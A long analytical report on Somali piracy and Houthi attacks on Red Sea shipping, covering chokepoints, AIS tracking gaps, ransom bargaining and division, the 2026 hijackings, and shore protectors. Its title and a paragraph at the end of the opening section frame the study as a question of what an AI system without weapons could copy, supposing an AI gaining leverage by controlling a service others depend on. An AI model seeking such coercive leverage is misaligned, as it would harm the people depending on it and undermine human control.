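# How Somali pirates and the Houthis gained power over shipping lanes, and what an AI without an armed force could copy

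## The shipping lanes off Somalia and Yemen, and the two groups that attacked them

The shortest sea route between Asia and Europe passes the coasts of Somalia and Yemen, and armed groups on both coasts have attacked merchant ships there. Somali pirates captured ships and crews and held them for ransom, mostly between 2005 and 2012. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that governs the capital, Sanaa, have fired missiles and drones at ships since late 2023, at first over Israel's war in Gaza and in 2026 over a conflict with Saudi Arabia. Most states treat neither group as a lawful government, and neither has a fleet that could fight a national navy. Both still drew foreign warships to the region and made shipowners spend money to avoid attacks.

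### The route and the way around it

A ship bound from Asia for Europe leaves the Indian Ocean through the Gulf of Aden, with Yemen to the north and Somalia to the south. At the western end of the gulf it enters the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 20 miles wide between Yemen and the Horn of Africa, and then sails the 1,400 miles of the Red Sea to the Suez Canal and the Mediterranean. By the figures in CFR's *Another Hormuz?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, 12 to 15 percent of the world's seaborne trade passes this way each year, along with 30 percent of container traffic. The trade is worth more than $1 trillion. Oil flows are smaller than at the Strait of Hormuz, the mouth of the Persian Gulf: about 4.2 million barrels a day crossed the Bab el-Mandeb in the first half of 2025, against almost 21 million at Hormuz. (The Bab el-Mandeb figure was already depressed.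 It had been 9.3 million in 2023.)

In this report, a chokepoint is a narrow passage that many ships use because every other route costs more. Ships can avoid the Bab el-Mandeb by going around the Cape of Good Hope, at the southern end of Africa, but this adds roughly 10 to 14 days to a voyage, according to Schuler (2026) in *Red Sea Corridor Slips Back Into Crisis as Houthi Threats Resurface*. The delay varies a lot by service. On one run jointly by the carriers Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, the Suez route saves 19 days westbound but only seven eastbound. Longer voyages also burn more fuel and require more ships to keep the same schedule.

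The detour roughly limits the harm that a group at the strait can do to trade between Asia and Europe, because the group cannot add to a shipowner's costs once the owner has decided to go around. Saudi Arabia has a worse alternative. It pipes four to five million barrels of oil a day to ports on the Red Sea, and it has relied on those ports in 2026 while Iran has disrupted traffic at Hormuz. A tanker that loads there for Asia and cannot go south has to sail north through Suez, along the Mediterranean and then around all of Africa. An attacker at the strait therefore has much more leverage over Saudi Arabia than over a German importer.

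### Who has a stake in one voyage

On 28 November 2026, six armed pirates boarded the container ship *Marsa Virgo* in the Gulf of Aden, 64 nautical miles southwest of Balhaf in Yemen. The crew shut themselves in the citadel, a fortified room, and regained control of the ship after the pirates left. Schuler (2026) reported in *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* that the authorities had not said why they left.

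Those six men threatened the property or lives of people in several countries. The ship's owner is in the United Arab Emirates, according to ABC News' *Armed men hijack UAE-owned cargo ship off Somali coast heightening tensions* (2026). The ship flies the flag of Panama, so Panama is its flag state, the country that registers the ship and whose law applies on board, whether or not it has warships nearby. Cargo on a container ship usually belongs to many firms, none of which chooses the route. Often a charterer, a company that hires the ship from its owner for a voyage or a period, also loses money on each day of delay. Insurers cover the hull and the cargo, and charge separately for war risk. The crew, who are in physical danger, often come from none of these countries.

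A voyage needs the consent of several parties. An owner may be willing while an insurer declines to cover the trip, and many seafarers' contracts allow them to refuse a voyage into a war zone. An attacker who wants to empty a lane therefore needs to frighten only one of these parties. A ship may also be attacked because of its links to any of them. When the Houthis threatened to resume attacks in March 2026, Jakob Larsen, head of safety and security at the shipping association BIMCO, warned that ships with business links to the United States or Israel ran the highest risk, and that others might be hit on purpose or by mistake.

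### AIS, and why traffic counts disagree

Most public figures on shipping traffic depend on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Its first purpose was to prevent collisions, but anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal, including someone choosing a target, so captains in dangerous waters often switch it off, or "go dark". *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026), written by a ship's captain, explains that going dark removes only the easiest public means of identifying a ship, which radar and satellites can still detect.

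A dark ship vanishes from the simplest counts, though. Analysts must then wait for it to reappear outside the danger area and fill the gap from satellite images, and the resulting counts can be poor. On 27 July 2026, a week after the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi Arabia, Rahman (2026) reported in *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo* that only 15 commodity vessels had crossed the strait on the Sunday. A day later, Hilotin described traffic through Bab al-Mandeb as steady in *Global Shipping Routes Split as Strait of Hormuz Traffic Slows*, also using tracking data. The two may not have counted the same classes of ship.

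Oil exports show the problem more exactly, because three firms estimated loadings at Yanbu, the main Saudi oil port on the Red Sea, for the same week, beginning 3 August (MarineLink, *Saudi Red Sea Crude Exports Go Dark Amidst Houthi Attacks*, 2026). Vortexa estimated 2.38 million barrels a day, down from 2.71 million the week before. Kpler estimated 1.78 million, down from 4.04 million, and AXSMarine estimated 850,000, up from about 420,000. The highest estimate was almost three times the lowest, and the firms disagreed on whether exports had risen or fallen. Counts of ships passing through Hormuz also differ. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats, reported that independent tracking showed between a few and a dozen or so transits a day, while US data showed about 30 (JMIC, 2026).

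This error probably tends to exaggerate how many ships stayed away, especially when the threat is greatest, because the ships under threat have the most reason to switch off their AIS transmitters. That helps a group that wants to look powerful. Container lines are easier to follow because they publish their schedules, and in autumn 2026 they were returning to the Red Sea. Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* cites Alphaliner's finding that 63 percent of container capacity between the Far East and Europe was on services through the Red Sea between 15 September and 15 October.

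### The two groups

Somali pirates operated in separate groups. The World Bank's *Pirate Trails*, a study with Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes a business centred on financiers, who collected on average 30 to 50 percent of a ransom. The gunmen who took the ships typically earned a fixed $30,000 to $75,000 per ship, and people on the coast sold them food, repairs and khat, a stimulant leaf. All of them wanted money. The study counts 179 hijacked ships between April 2005 and December 2012, and ransoms of more than $400 million. The pirates governed no territory and relied on stretches of coast where nobody stopped them from anchoring a captured ship. Their equipment was simple, mainly rifles and small fast boats, and a captured fishing vessel could carry them far out to sea. Pirates still work this way. On 29 October 2026 twelve armed men took an Iranian fishing dhow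 about 185 nautical miles off Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of Somalia, and the Indian Navy freed it four days later, according to MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026). A long quiet period separated the two waves of piracy. *武装海盗在亚丁湾劫持了一艘商船* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, dates the European Union's naval operation against piracy, Atalanta, to 2008 and the marked fall in hijackings to 2013, though that sequence does not establish that the warships caused the fall.

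The Houthis, who call themselves Ansar Allah, began as a movement of Zaydi Shia Muslims in northern Yemen and captured Sanaa in 2014. They now rule the part of the country where most Yemenis live, according to DeCamp's *Yemen's Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman* (2026). Most states recognize a rival Yemeni government, which Saudi Arabia supports with air power and money. Iran gives the Houthis weapons, training and intelligence, though CFR describes them as an independent partner of Iran. Their demands have been political. They presented their first attacks on shipping as a protest against Israel's campaign in Gaza, and the embargo of July 2026 as retaliation for a blockade, according to Global News' *Iran-backed Houthis say they will block Saudi shipping at Red Sea gateway*. The ceasefire terms they sent to Riyadh in November 2026 also include a financial demand,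 that oil revenue go to public salaries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. Their missiles and drones can reach ships from well inland. Since 15 November 2026, when government troops withdrew to defend the southern port of Aden, the Houthis have also been free to reoccupy Perim Island, in the strait. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026) points out that armed speedboats from there could stop and board ships, which missiles cannot do. By 24 November, military sources placed Houthi forces about 60 kilometres from Aden, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthi advance toward Aden threatens Saudi Arabia, global shipping*.

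The main dates are listed below. The last is a sailing date that Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced in mid-November, according to *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services* (Schuler, 2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2005 | Start of the period in which pirates hijack 179 ships, up to December 2012 | World Bank |
| 2008 | The European Union begins Operation Atalanta against Somali piracy | Sputnik |
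| 2013 | Hijackings fall markedly | Sputnik |
| 19 November 2023 | Houthi forces seize the *Galaxy Leader* off Yemen | Schuler |
| March to May 2025 | The United States attacks Houthi bases, then reaches a ceasefire with the group | CFR |
| Mid-November 2025 | The Houthis pause large-scale attacks on ships after a ceasefire in Gaza | Schuler |
| March 2026 | The Houthis enter the Iran war by firing missiles at southern Israel | CFR |
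| 20 July 2026 | The Houthis declare a maritime embargo on Saudi Arabia | MarineLink |
| September 2026 | The Houthis take the port of Mokha and islands near the strait; a government offensive follows in October | CFR |
| 15 November 2026 | Government forces withdraw from the Bab el-Mandeb area | The Maritime Executive |
| 30 November 2026 | The Houthis announce a ceasefire offer to Saudi Arabia, which has not yet replied | Hürriyet Daily News |
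| 4 December 2026 | Planned start of the return of a further Asia–Europe container service to Suez | Schuler |

### Ransom, denial and safe-passage fees

A group near a shipping lane can seize a ship and demand a ransom, but it has to hold the ship until the bargaining ends. Pirates hijacked the tanker *Asana* off Yemen on 17 July 2026 and still held it more than four months later. Only the owners of captured ships pay ransom, one at a time, so pirates get no money from the ships they don't catch.

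The group can instead use denial, which means making the passage too dangerous to use without capturing ships or physically closing it. Denial requires weapons that can reach the lane and an occasional hit. It also affects ships that nobody has fired at, because their owners have heard about the attacks on others. The Houthis began their campaign by capturing the *Galaxy Leader*, but by March 2026 it was the only ship they had seized out of more than 100 they had targeted. Denial on its own earns no income. When an owner sends a ship around Africa, none of the money spent on fuel and crew reaches Yemen. The attacker may, however, gain a concession from a government that wants the lane open again.

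The group can also charge ships for safe passage. Ships pay this fee in advance for a promise not to attack, whereas a ransom is paid after a capture. The Maritime Executive reports that the Houthis, desperately short of money, see the strait as a possible source of revenue and often cite the fees that Egypt charges for the Suez Canal. The comparison is weak, because Egypt maintains a canal, while the Houthis would be charging ships not to be attacked. Fees are in one way the hardest of the three to collect, because the payer has to believe both that ships that refuse will be attacked and that ships that pay won't be. A group with a record of hitting the wrong vessel will struggle to convince shipowners that paying will protect them.

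### Position, violence and other people's reactions

All of these methods depend on position, which means being close enough to interfere with a route that others need. Somali pirates and the Houthis had position because of where they lived. But position alone does not easily explain what shipping lines did in the autumn of 2026. The Houthis took ground around the strait in September, and in the same weeks container lines were sending most of their Far East–Europe capacity past it. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced the return of three more services on 16 November, the day after government troops gave up the area, though the companies had surely made the decision earlier. The lines came back because they chose to believe the Houthis, who had said they would attack only ships with Saudi or Israeli connections.

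In the spring of 2026, by contrast, the reaction came before the violence. By 2 March, two Houthi officials had told reporters that attacks would resume, but nobody had confirmed a new strike on a ship. Larsen already expected insurance rates to rise "manyfold" and thought that ships with American or Israeli ties would probably find no cover at all. This reaction would not have come without the sinkings and deaths of the two previous years, so such reactions may be a lasting effect of earlier violence rather than a separate source of power.

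What an artificial intelligence (AI) system with no armed force could copy depends on how much of what the pirates and the Houthis achieved came from their position, how much from violence, and how much from the reactions of insurers, shipowners and governments. An AI system might well hold a comparable position by running part of a service that other people depend on, and it might alarm them, but it could not board a ship. If the reactions of others mattered most, and if something other than violence can trigger them, the lack of weapons would limit an AI system less than it seems to.

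## Holding ships and crews for ransom off Somalia

Ransom is the easiest part of the pirates' power to analyze, because investigators later traced some of the money. Pirates could seize a ship quickly, but getting paid took months of bargaining with the owner. They could have taken the owner's money and kept the ship, but they mostly didn't. Of the 179 hijacked ships in the World Bank study, pirates released 154 for a ransom.

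### One hijacking, step by step

In the most common arrangement, three to five investors, sometimes more, put $5,000 to $10,000 each into a hijacking expedition, and a leader spent the money on weapons, fuel, food, water and khat. An expedition with two skiffs (small, fast open boats) cost about $30,000. These figures come from the World Bank, whose team interviewed more than 30 people involved in piracy. Anja Shortland, an economist who studies the business of kidnapping, wrote in a 2013 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that dozens of men would beg for a place, so organizers paid only those who came back with a ship. By her figures, a man had an 80 percent chance of returning without a ship and a 5 percent chance of death or prison.

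To attack ships far from land, pirates often used a captured vessel as their mother ship. The EU's naval force reported the seizure of a fishing boat the day before pirates took the tanker *Honour 25* in April 2026, and believed the pirates had launched the attack from that boat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Somali Forces Free Second Tanker Held by Pirates for Five Months*.

The pirates then had to climb onto the ship. The first man aboard ran the greatest risk and earned a bonus of up to $10,000, or in some cases a car. The pirates needed the crew as hostages and to sail the ship. A crew that reaches a citadel in time prevents both, which may be why the men who boarded the *Marsa Virgo* in November 2026 gave up. Garowe Online's *Somali Pirates Release UAE-Owned Cargo Ship in Gulf of Aden, Crew Safe* (2026) describes their departure as a release, although they seem to have held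 no hostages.

If they did capture the crew, the pirates sailed to a stretch of Somali coast where a clan or militia would let them anchor. Other armed men then took over guard duty. Traders supplied food, khat, alcohol and phone credit against the future ransom and recorded each sale. Goods cost at least three times the normal price, and lenders charged up to 100 percent interest, so a pirate who took $10 of phone credit owed $20. Some gangs also fined their own men. They fined a man $5,000 and dismissed him for mistreating the captive crew, presumably because the ransom depended on the crew, and fined him $10,000 for refusing an order. Nobody knows how many gangs had such rules. Many gunmen owed so much by the end that they went back to sea.

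An interpreter came aboard to estimate what the ship would fetch and to conduct the talks, for a fee of $10,000 to $20,000. On the owner's side, London law firms that specialized in piracy could start work within half an hour of a hijacking. They advised on whether a payment was legal, and some of them bargained, but they told the World Bank team that the owner usually controlled the decisions. As far as they could remember they had always paid in cash, and they told the bank what the cash was for. (In at least two cases the pirates' negotiator also accepted a private bank transfer, so his interests and the gang's were not quite the same.)

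The owner's side dropped the money at the ship. The pirates brought people with machines to check for forged notes, and counting two or three million dollars took a while. A bookkeeper collected what each man owed. Then the pirates left and the ship sailed. By 2011 the two sides were signing written ransom agreements, which no court would have enforced.

### What the pirates collected

The World Bank study estimates total ransoms at $339 million to $413 million. This looks like a margin of error but isn't one. The team knew the amount paid in 109 of the 154 cases, and the lower figure counts only those. For the others they estimated each ransom with a linear equation, based on the size of the ship, the type of cargo, the length of the negotiations, and the size and nationality of the crew. The higher figure adds these estimates to the known amounts. (The text mentions 55 missing amounts,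 but 154 minus 109 is 45.)

Known ransoms averaged about $3.1 million, while the equation's estimates for the missing cases averaged only about half that. The true total could lie outside the range, since much of the range depends on what secretive shipowners, lawyers and security firms were willing to disclose. The World Bank's *Piracy in Somalia* gives an earlier count, over a somewhat shorter period, of 149 ransomed ships and $315 million to $385 million in ransoms.

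The average known ransom rose from $1.44 million in 2008 to $5.04 million in 2011. The pirates collected more in 2011 than in any other year, at least $151 million, although they captured only 31 ships, down from 50 in 2010. They were still collecting ransoms for ships captured earlier, and the number they held fell from 28 at the end of 2010 to seven a year later. Because ransom income peaked after captures had begun to fall, it is a poor guide to how strong the pirates were at the time.

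Investors also began to hold out for higher ransoms. More than 250 of them were active at the height of the business, according to MarineLink. Before 2010 they could count on another capture, so it made sense to settle and send the boats out again. Once foreign navies had made the next capture doubtful, it made more sense to keep the ship and wait for a better offer.

### Dividing a $3 million ransom

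An expedition's financing determined who got the ransom, and the World Bank study describes three schemes. In the artisanal scheme, relatives pooled their own weapons and ladders, spent no more than $300 and had little success. In the cooperative scheme, several investors shared 25 to 30 percent of the ransom in proportion to what each had put in. In the individualistic scheme, one rich backer took 50 to 75 percent and commanded the men at sea and on land. The backer of the *Thor Star* hijacking took three quarters of the ransom in 2009.

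Under the cooperative scheme, each man in the boats would have earned $30,000 to $75,000 from a ransom of $3 million, which is close to the average of the known payments. The study mistakenly gives this share as 0.01 to 0.025 percent of an average ransom. The correct figure, 1 to 2.5 percent, is in the summary by UNODC (2013), the UN crime office that co-wrote the study. The ten men in this table are an assumption, because the number varied.

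| Who is paid | Highest shares for investors and boat crew | Lowest shares for investors and boat crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors, 30% or 25% | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| Ten men at sea, $75,000 or $30,000 each | $750,000 | $300,000 |
| Interpreter | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Left for guards, suppliers and hosts | $1,330,000 | $1,940,000 |

People who never went to sea received the remaining 44 to 65 percent of the money. If the ship lay off Xarardheere, $600,000 of that went to the Islamist militia al-Shabaab, which had agreed with pirates there on a 20 percent share of the total. Guards, cooks, khat sellers and everyone else shared the other $730,000 to $1.34 million.

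One real case fits the table well. A reformed pirate told the World Bank team that, from a $2.5 million ransom, his investor received about $800,000 and he received $40,000. He spent $10,000 on a car and $10,000 on leisure, and lent $20,000 to a friend who put it into another expedition, which failed.

Shortland gives a higher figure for the shore in her SIPRI essay. She reports, from a separate World Bank model, that up to 86 percent of the average ransom ended up on land, and that investors and boat crews earned only a normal return for the risk. This would leave them $420,000 of a $3 million ransom. Judging by the other numbers, investors probably did better than that. If 15 percent of expeditions succeed, and a success pays the investors $750,000 to $900,000, then an expedition that costs $30,000 earns them about four times their stake on average, before any costs of holding the ship.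 Part of the gap may come from how the money was counted, since gunmen handed much of their pay straight to the suppliers. By either estimate, the shore took a very large part of the money. *Pirate Trails* says that financiers got the bulk of it, which is true only of single backers.

If a backer took 75 percent of a $3 million ransom and ten gunmen got $75,000 each, nothing would have been left for the guards and hosts on the coast, so the backer must have paid them out of his own share.

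### Why owners paid and pirates let go

Neither side could sue the other, so an owner who paid had no remedy if the pirates stayed on board, and pirates who left before being paid had no way to collect. In *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, a King's College London interview, Shortland says this problem was what first puzzled her: pirates kept ships worth millions in plain view of the coast for months, and then somehow a ransom arrived and the ship left.

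Owners had strong reasons to pay. The ship earned nothing at anchor, the cargo deteriorated, and armed pirates held the crew. The London lawyers defended ransom payments by citing the right to life. Some owners came to regard ransoms as a cost of doing business. The United States had sanctioned two pirate leaders in 2010, and these owners worried that it might ban payments altogether.

An owner will pay only if paying is likely to work. Suppose the owner loses an amount *V* if the ship never comes back, and believes pirates release a ship after payment with probability *p*. A purely commercial owner should then pay at most *p* times *V*. If *V* is $20 million, raising *p* from 50 to 95 percent raises that limit from $10 million to $19 million. Actual ransoms were far lower because owners bargained, but the example shows why a reputation for releasing ships was worth money to pirates.

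All the gangs shared a reputation, though, and a gang that planned to retire after one ransom could profit by taking the money and asking for more. Investors who meant to finance another expedition had reason to prevent this, as did the people on shore who lived off captive ships. Shortland argues in the SIPRI essay that owners would have been reluctant to pay top prices if rival gangs had fought over ships or recaptured those just released. For *Pirate Ransom Negotiations*, Donohue, Pugh and Sabrie interviewed two former pirates living in Europe, who described the trade similarly. They said that a gang let a ship go once it had the money, and that its network kept others from seizing the ship again at once. The 154 ransomed ships are better evidence about the whole business than the accounts of two men, which are thin evidence on their own.

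Shortland describes Somali piracy in these years as largely non-violent, which is fair compared with war, but the World Bank counted 82 to 97 casualties. The bargain worked because the pirates could hurt the crew but usually had more to gain by keeping them alive.

### What set the price and the delay

The owner knows roughly how much the ship is worth to the firm, but the pirates have to guess. Waiting costs more for an owner with more to lose, so an owner who holds out for months gives the pirates some reason to think that the owner is poor, and they lower the price. Economists call this screening. The seller starts with a high price and uses each refusal to separate richer buyers from poorer ones.

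Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, tested the idea on thousands of captives whom Spanish ransoming teams bought back from Algiers between 1575 and 1692. Captives held longer cost less, but this could be because pirates bargained longer over captives who were plainly worth less. To account for this, the economists used delays caused by distance. Families who lived far from the ports, and from the cities where the ransoming teams were based, took longer to hear the news and send money, however much they were willing to pay, and the pirates could not easily tell this delay from a bargaining tactic. An extra year in captivity lowered the price by about 8 percent. Being a year older at capture lowered it by only about 1 percent, so aging explains little of the drop.

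A captive was worth more to the Spanish buyers than to the pirates. The buyers kept an estimated 54 percent of that difference, the pirates got 32 percent, and delay wasted the other 14 percent. The pirates would have done better by selling captives in groups of ten, because the average value of a group is easier to guess than the value of one captive. Somali pirates captured crews along with their ships, so they were in effect already selling captives in groups.

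De Groot, Rablen and Shortland (2012), in *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates*, analyzed 179 hijackings and interviewed ransom negotiators. They found that ransoms were low after short talks, highest after talks of intermediate length, and low again after very long ones. If waiting simply wore the pirates down, ransoms should have fallen steadily as talks went on.

The curve most likely mixes different kinds of pirates and owners. Well-organized gangs could wait longer and got larger ransoms, while amateurs took less, according to Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* (2014), which summarizes the study. Talks that lasted more than a year may mostly have involved owners who had little money. If so, settling fast would not by itself have lowered an owner's ransom, and the hump is weak evidence of how waiting would affect the ransom for any particular ship. The cost of holding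 captives also differed. A slave owner in Algiers could put a captive to work, whereas Somali pirates had to feed hostages, pay guards and buy diesel to make drinking water, and by 2011 they were holding hostages for eight months on average.

In ransom negotiations, shipowners pretended to be poorer than they were and pirates pretended to be more sophisticated, according to Hiiraan Online's *How to negotiate with pirates in the Horn of Africa* (2012). Bigger and newer ships cost more to free. The strongest influence on the price was the "reference ransom", the amount pirates had recently obtained for a similar ship, which they often knew even when the payment was supposed to be secret. In 2008, Spain paid $1.2 million for a fishing boat, the *Playa de Bakio*. This was more than twice what anyone had paid for a boat of that type, and it became the new minimum.

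De Groot and his co-authors also found that naval enforcement drove ransoms up. Nautilus reports that the pirates' total income stayed about the same as captures fell, with about $200 million paid in 2012, but the World Bank's figure for that year is at most about $40 million. By the end, higher ransoms no longer made up for the drop in captures.

### Insurance for ransoms

The Spanish payment created what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal. An owner with a captive crew wants them back quickly and will not have to pay the next owner's ransom. Shortland argues in *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* that quick, high payments raise later ransoms and attract new kidnappers.

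A shipowner could cover piracy under an ordinary hull policy, a war-risk policy or separate kidnap-and-ransom insurance, which owners bought when they wanted higher limits or found the other cover too expensive. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (Shortland, 2017) finds that the way insurers organized the kidnap-and-ransom market kept ransoms down, even though insured owners were spending someone else's money. All kidnap cover goes through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace where about 20 syndicates compete for customers but follow the same procedure once someone is captive. They share information about past ransoms, and Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate that breaks the rules, according to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*.

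The negotiating procedure is mostly meant to make the paying side look poor. Negotiators call it "wringing the towel dry". The kidnappers keep pressing until the little extra money they can get no longer covers the cost of keeping the hostage. Intersec's *Held to ransom* explains that advisers therefore prefer to put forward a relatively poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, and that companies do not tell employees about the insurance.

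This discipline failed off Somalia, where the average ransom more than tripled in three years. One reason may be that the insurers did not control everyone who paid ransoms. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) notes that uninsured victims, who are sometimes represented by governments, can pay high ransoms and make it harder for insurers to resist the next demand. More expensive ships and more stubborn pirates could also account for some of the rise.

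### The six ships of 2026

The revival of piracy in 2026 tests how much the old bargain depended on a certain kind of victim. One former pirate told Donohue and colleagues that his gang had learned which owners could pay and which countries they came from. The pirates of 2026 seem less selective. The *Honour 25* could carry only about 3,000 tons. The *Sibu 1*, an Eritrean-flagged tanker, was under US sanctions for allegedly belonging to the "shadow fleet" that moves Iranian petroleum products.

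ABC News' *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (2026) lists six commercial vessels that pirates seized between 21 April and 20 August. Four of them were free by 29 September. The International Maritime Bureau recorded only five hijackings worldwide in the first half of the year, but Somali pirates took 94 percent of all crew hostages in that period.

| Ship | Seized | Position on 29 September 2026 |
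| --- | --- | --- |
| *Honour 25* | 21 April | Retaken by Puntland's maritime police after 161 days |
| *Sward* | 26 April | Released after 138 days, reportedly for a ransom |
| *Eureka* | 2 May | Captive |
| *Asana* | 17 July | Captive |
| *Lutuf* | 17 August | Free, apparently after an operation led by Turkish forces |
| *Sibu 1* | 20 August | Retaken by Puntland's maritime police after about five weeks |

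The *Sward* is the one ship that followed the old pattern. *Somali Pirates Free the MV Sward After 138 Days* (Diarra, 2026) reported that pirates freed the ship and its crew of 17 after a ransom. While they held the ship, they used it to capture two Iranian fishing boats and the *Lutuf*, according to allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026). The evidence for the ransom comes from unnamed security sources, and officials in Puntland and in Somalia's federal government disagree about whether money or military pressure has been freeing ships.

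Only one of the four resolved cases ended in a ransom, a much lower share than 154 of 179. The sample is tiny, and the result partly reflects a decision by Puntland, whose president promised to fight the pirates "without mercy". The kind of ships taken probably mattered too.

### When the owner cannot or will not pay

Pirates can collect a ransom only if someone has the money and is free to send it. For a sanctioned tanker, there may be no such person. The manager of the *Sibu 1* in the United Arab Emirates might have wanted to pay, but a bank or a London insurer would have taken a legal risk by helping. The shipowners who feared sanctions on pirates in 2010 were at least not under sanctions themselves. No account of the negotiations over the *Sibu 1* has come out, so something else may have prevented a deal, and the pirates held the ship for only five weeks. The maritime police then retook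 it, according to *US-sanctioned oil tanker Sibu 1 rescued from Somali pirates* (2026).

The *Honour 25* case lasted longer and ended worse. Unconfirmed reports put the pirates' demand at $3 million. The tanker was small and was carrying 18,500 barrels of oil products to Mogadishu, worth perhaps $1.7 million at $90 a barrel, roughly the price of crude in mid-September. If the reported demand is right, the pirates were asking for about the average ransom of the boom years for a ship that may not have been worth that much. A reference ransom helps the two sides agree when the next owner resembles the last one, but here it may have made agreement harder.

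If a ship's owner has no money, pirates can lower the ransom, as the Algerian captors did, or keep waiting, as some did for up to three years in the earlier wave. They can also look for someone else to pay. Most of the crew of the *Honour 25* came from Pakistan, whose government tried diplomacy. Another option is to use the ship for more hijackings. All of these options take time, which costs the pirates money and gives the authorities on shore a chance to prepare a rescue.

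On 29 September 2026 Puntland's maritime police took back the *Honour 25*. Five crew members were dead (three Pakistanis, an Indian and a national of Myanmar) and four were injured. According to the police, pirates killed the five before the force regained control (Faruk, 2026, *Police in Somalia say pirates killed 5 crew members of a hijacked tanker*). The police detained 16 suspects, and at least 11 others escaped. The official report that The Maritime Executive cited that day mentioned only injuries among the pirates. The police account comes from the force that stormed the ship, so it remains unclear exactly when the five died and whether the assault led to the killings.

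Hostages protect pirates only while the other side prefers to wait. An owner who is close to a deal wants the police to stay away, because a rescue endangers the crew and a ransom will probably bring them home. This reason for waiting has more to do with the crew's safety than the pirates', and it gets weaker with every month that no deal is in sight. Once an assault has begun, the threat to kill hostages doesn't help the pirates either, because killing hostages would destroy the only thing they have to sell.

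If this goes on, pirates should lose interest in ships that nobody will ransom and might return to better-insured ones. The boarding of the *Marsa Virgo* in November could be an early sign of that, but it is a single case, and the crew got to the citadel first.

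## Why pirates and the Houthis needed a safe coast

The gangs that held the *Honour 25* and the *Sibu 1* had ships and hostages but no safe base, meaning territory where an armed group can hold captives, store weapons and recover without an enemy overrunning it. Puntland's police reached both gangs in September 2026. Position, by contrast, means only closeness to a shipping route. Pirates could make up for poor position with a mother ship, and by November 2005 they were attacking ships almost 400 nautical miles from the Somali coast. They still had to bring each captured ship back to a place where it could stay anchored for months.

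Few places on the Somali coast were suitable for holding hijacked ships. The World Bank's *The Pirates of Somalia* (2013) counts only 27 anchorages for 149 hijacked ships. Tooxin, a fishing village near the tip of the Horn of Africa, is right beside the route from East Africa to the Gulf of Aden. But it hosted no hijacked ship or pirate group between 1991 and 2007, according to Westberg's *Bloodshed and Breaking Wave* (2015), a study based on fieldwork along the coast.

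### Pirates and their protectors

Shortland and Federico Varese, a criminologist at Oxford, tried to explain this pattern in *The Business of Pirate Protection* (2012), using a theory that criminologists had developed to study mafias. The theory distinguishes the people who commit a crime from the protector, who controls the territory and shelters them in return for a share of the loot or a favour. The protector also settles disputes and stops other criminals from stealing the loot. Only one protector can run a given territory, though a rival may take it by force.

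They concluded from the routes of hijacked ships, field interviews and Somali press reports that clan elders and their militias played this part off Somalia. The militias guarded ships at anchor, and the elders had ways of reaching agreement when a ship passed through the waters of several clans. This would explain why rival gangs did not seize released ships again. It also explains why an investor would put money into a hijacking, since someone on shore could still enforce his claim two years into the talks.

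The pirates and their protectors were probably less separate at the start. An informant from Xarardheere told Westberg that Mohamed Abdi Hassan, the pirate leader known as Afweyne, had been a shareholder in a fishing and livestock company with its own armed vehicles. The informant said the shareholders formed the first pirate group after the fishing business failed in 2005. If so, these pirates brought some of their own protection, but the account comes from only one person.

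### Taxing trade or taxing piracy

Pirates harmed the villages that hosted them. They scared off trading boats from Yemen and India, which raised local prices, and their money weakened the elders' authority. Suppose a protector earns *T* a year from taxing trade and would lose a fraction *d* of it by letting pirates in. He gains only if the pirates pay him more than *d* times *T*, plus enough to make up for the other trouble they cause. That is a lot of money at a busy port, but on a desert coast with no road, *T* is close to zero, so even a modest fee is worth taking.

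Shortland and Varese (2014), in *Protector's Choice*, tested this on the places where pirates moored hijacked ships between 2005 and 2012. The major ports of Berbera, Mogadishu and Kismayo did not appear in reports of ships held for ransom, according to the University of Oxford's *Study pinpoints where and why only parts of Somalia protect the pirates* (2014). The anchorages lay far from trade routes, mostly on disputed stretches of coast in Puntland and central Somalia. Attacks in those areas surged before local elections and during fights between rivals over territory, when clan leaders need money.

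The Oxford summary compares the $70 million to $100 million a year that al-Shabaab made from taxes and extortion in southern Somalia with total ransoms of about $50 million a year. Even if al-Shabaab had taken a share of every ransom in the country, it would have made only about $10 million a year at the 20 percent it charged in Xarardheere. A better comparison would be between that $10 million and the income al-Shabaab would have lost from trade that the pirates drove away, which nobody has measured.

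The group's behaviour in two towns is better evidence. *Explaining the Economic Geography of Somali Piracy* (Shortland, 2014) points out that Kismayo, a trading port, never tolerated piracy during years of Islamist rule. When Islamist militias took Xarardheere in 2010, the local al-Shabaab representative let piracy continue and charged a "development fee". Sharia law forbids piracy in both places, so religious doctrine can't explain the difference, but the trade available to tax could.

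Two towns also turned against the pirates. Bosasso, in northern Puntland, had a reputation for piracy from 2005 to 2008. After a ban on livestock exports ended in 2009, customs duties became a significant source of local revenue, and the authorities began jailing pirates and freeing hostages. Eyl, the "pirate capital" of 2008, cleared its anchorage in 2009, shortly after the local clan's candidate became president of Puntland, according to Shortland's *Want to stop Somali piracy?* in The Conversation. She attributes this to the end of an expensive election campaign.

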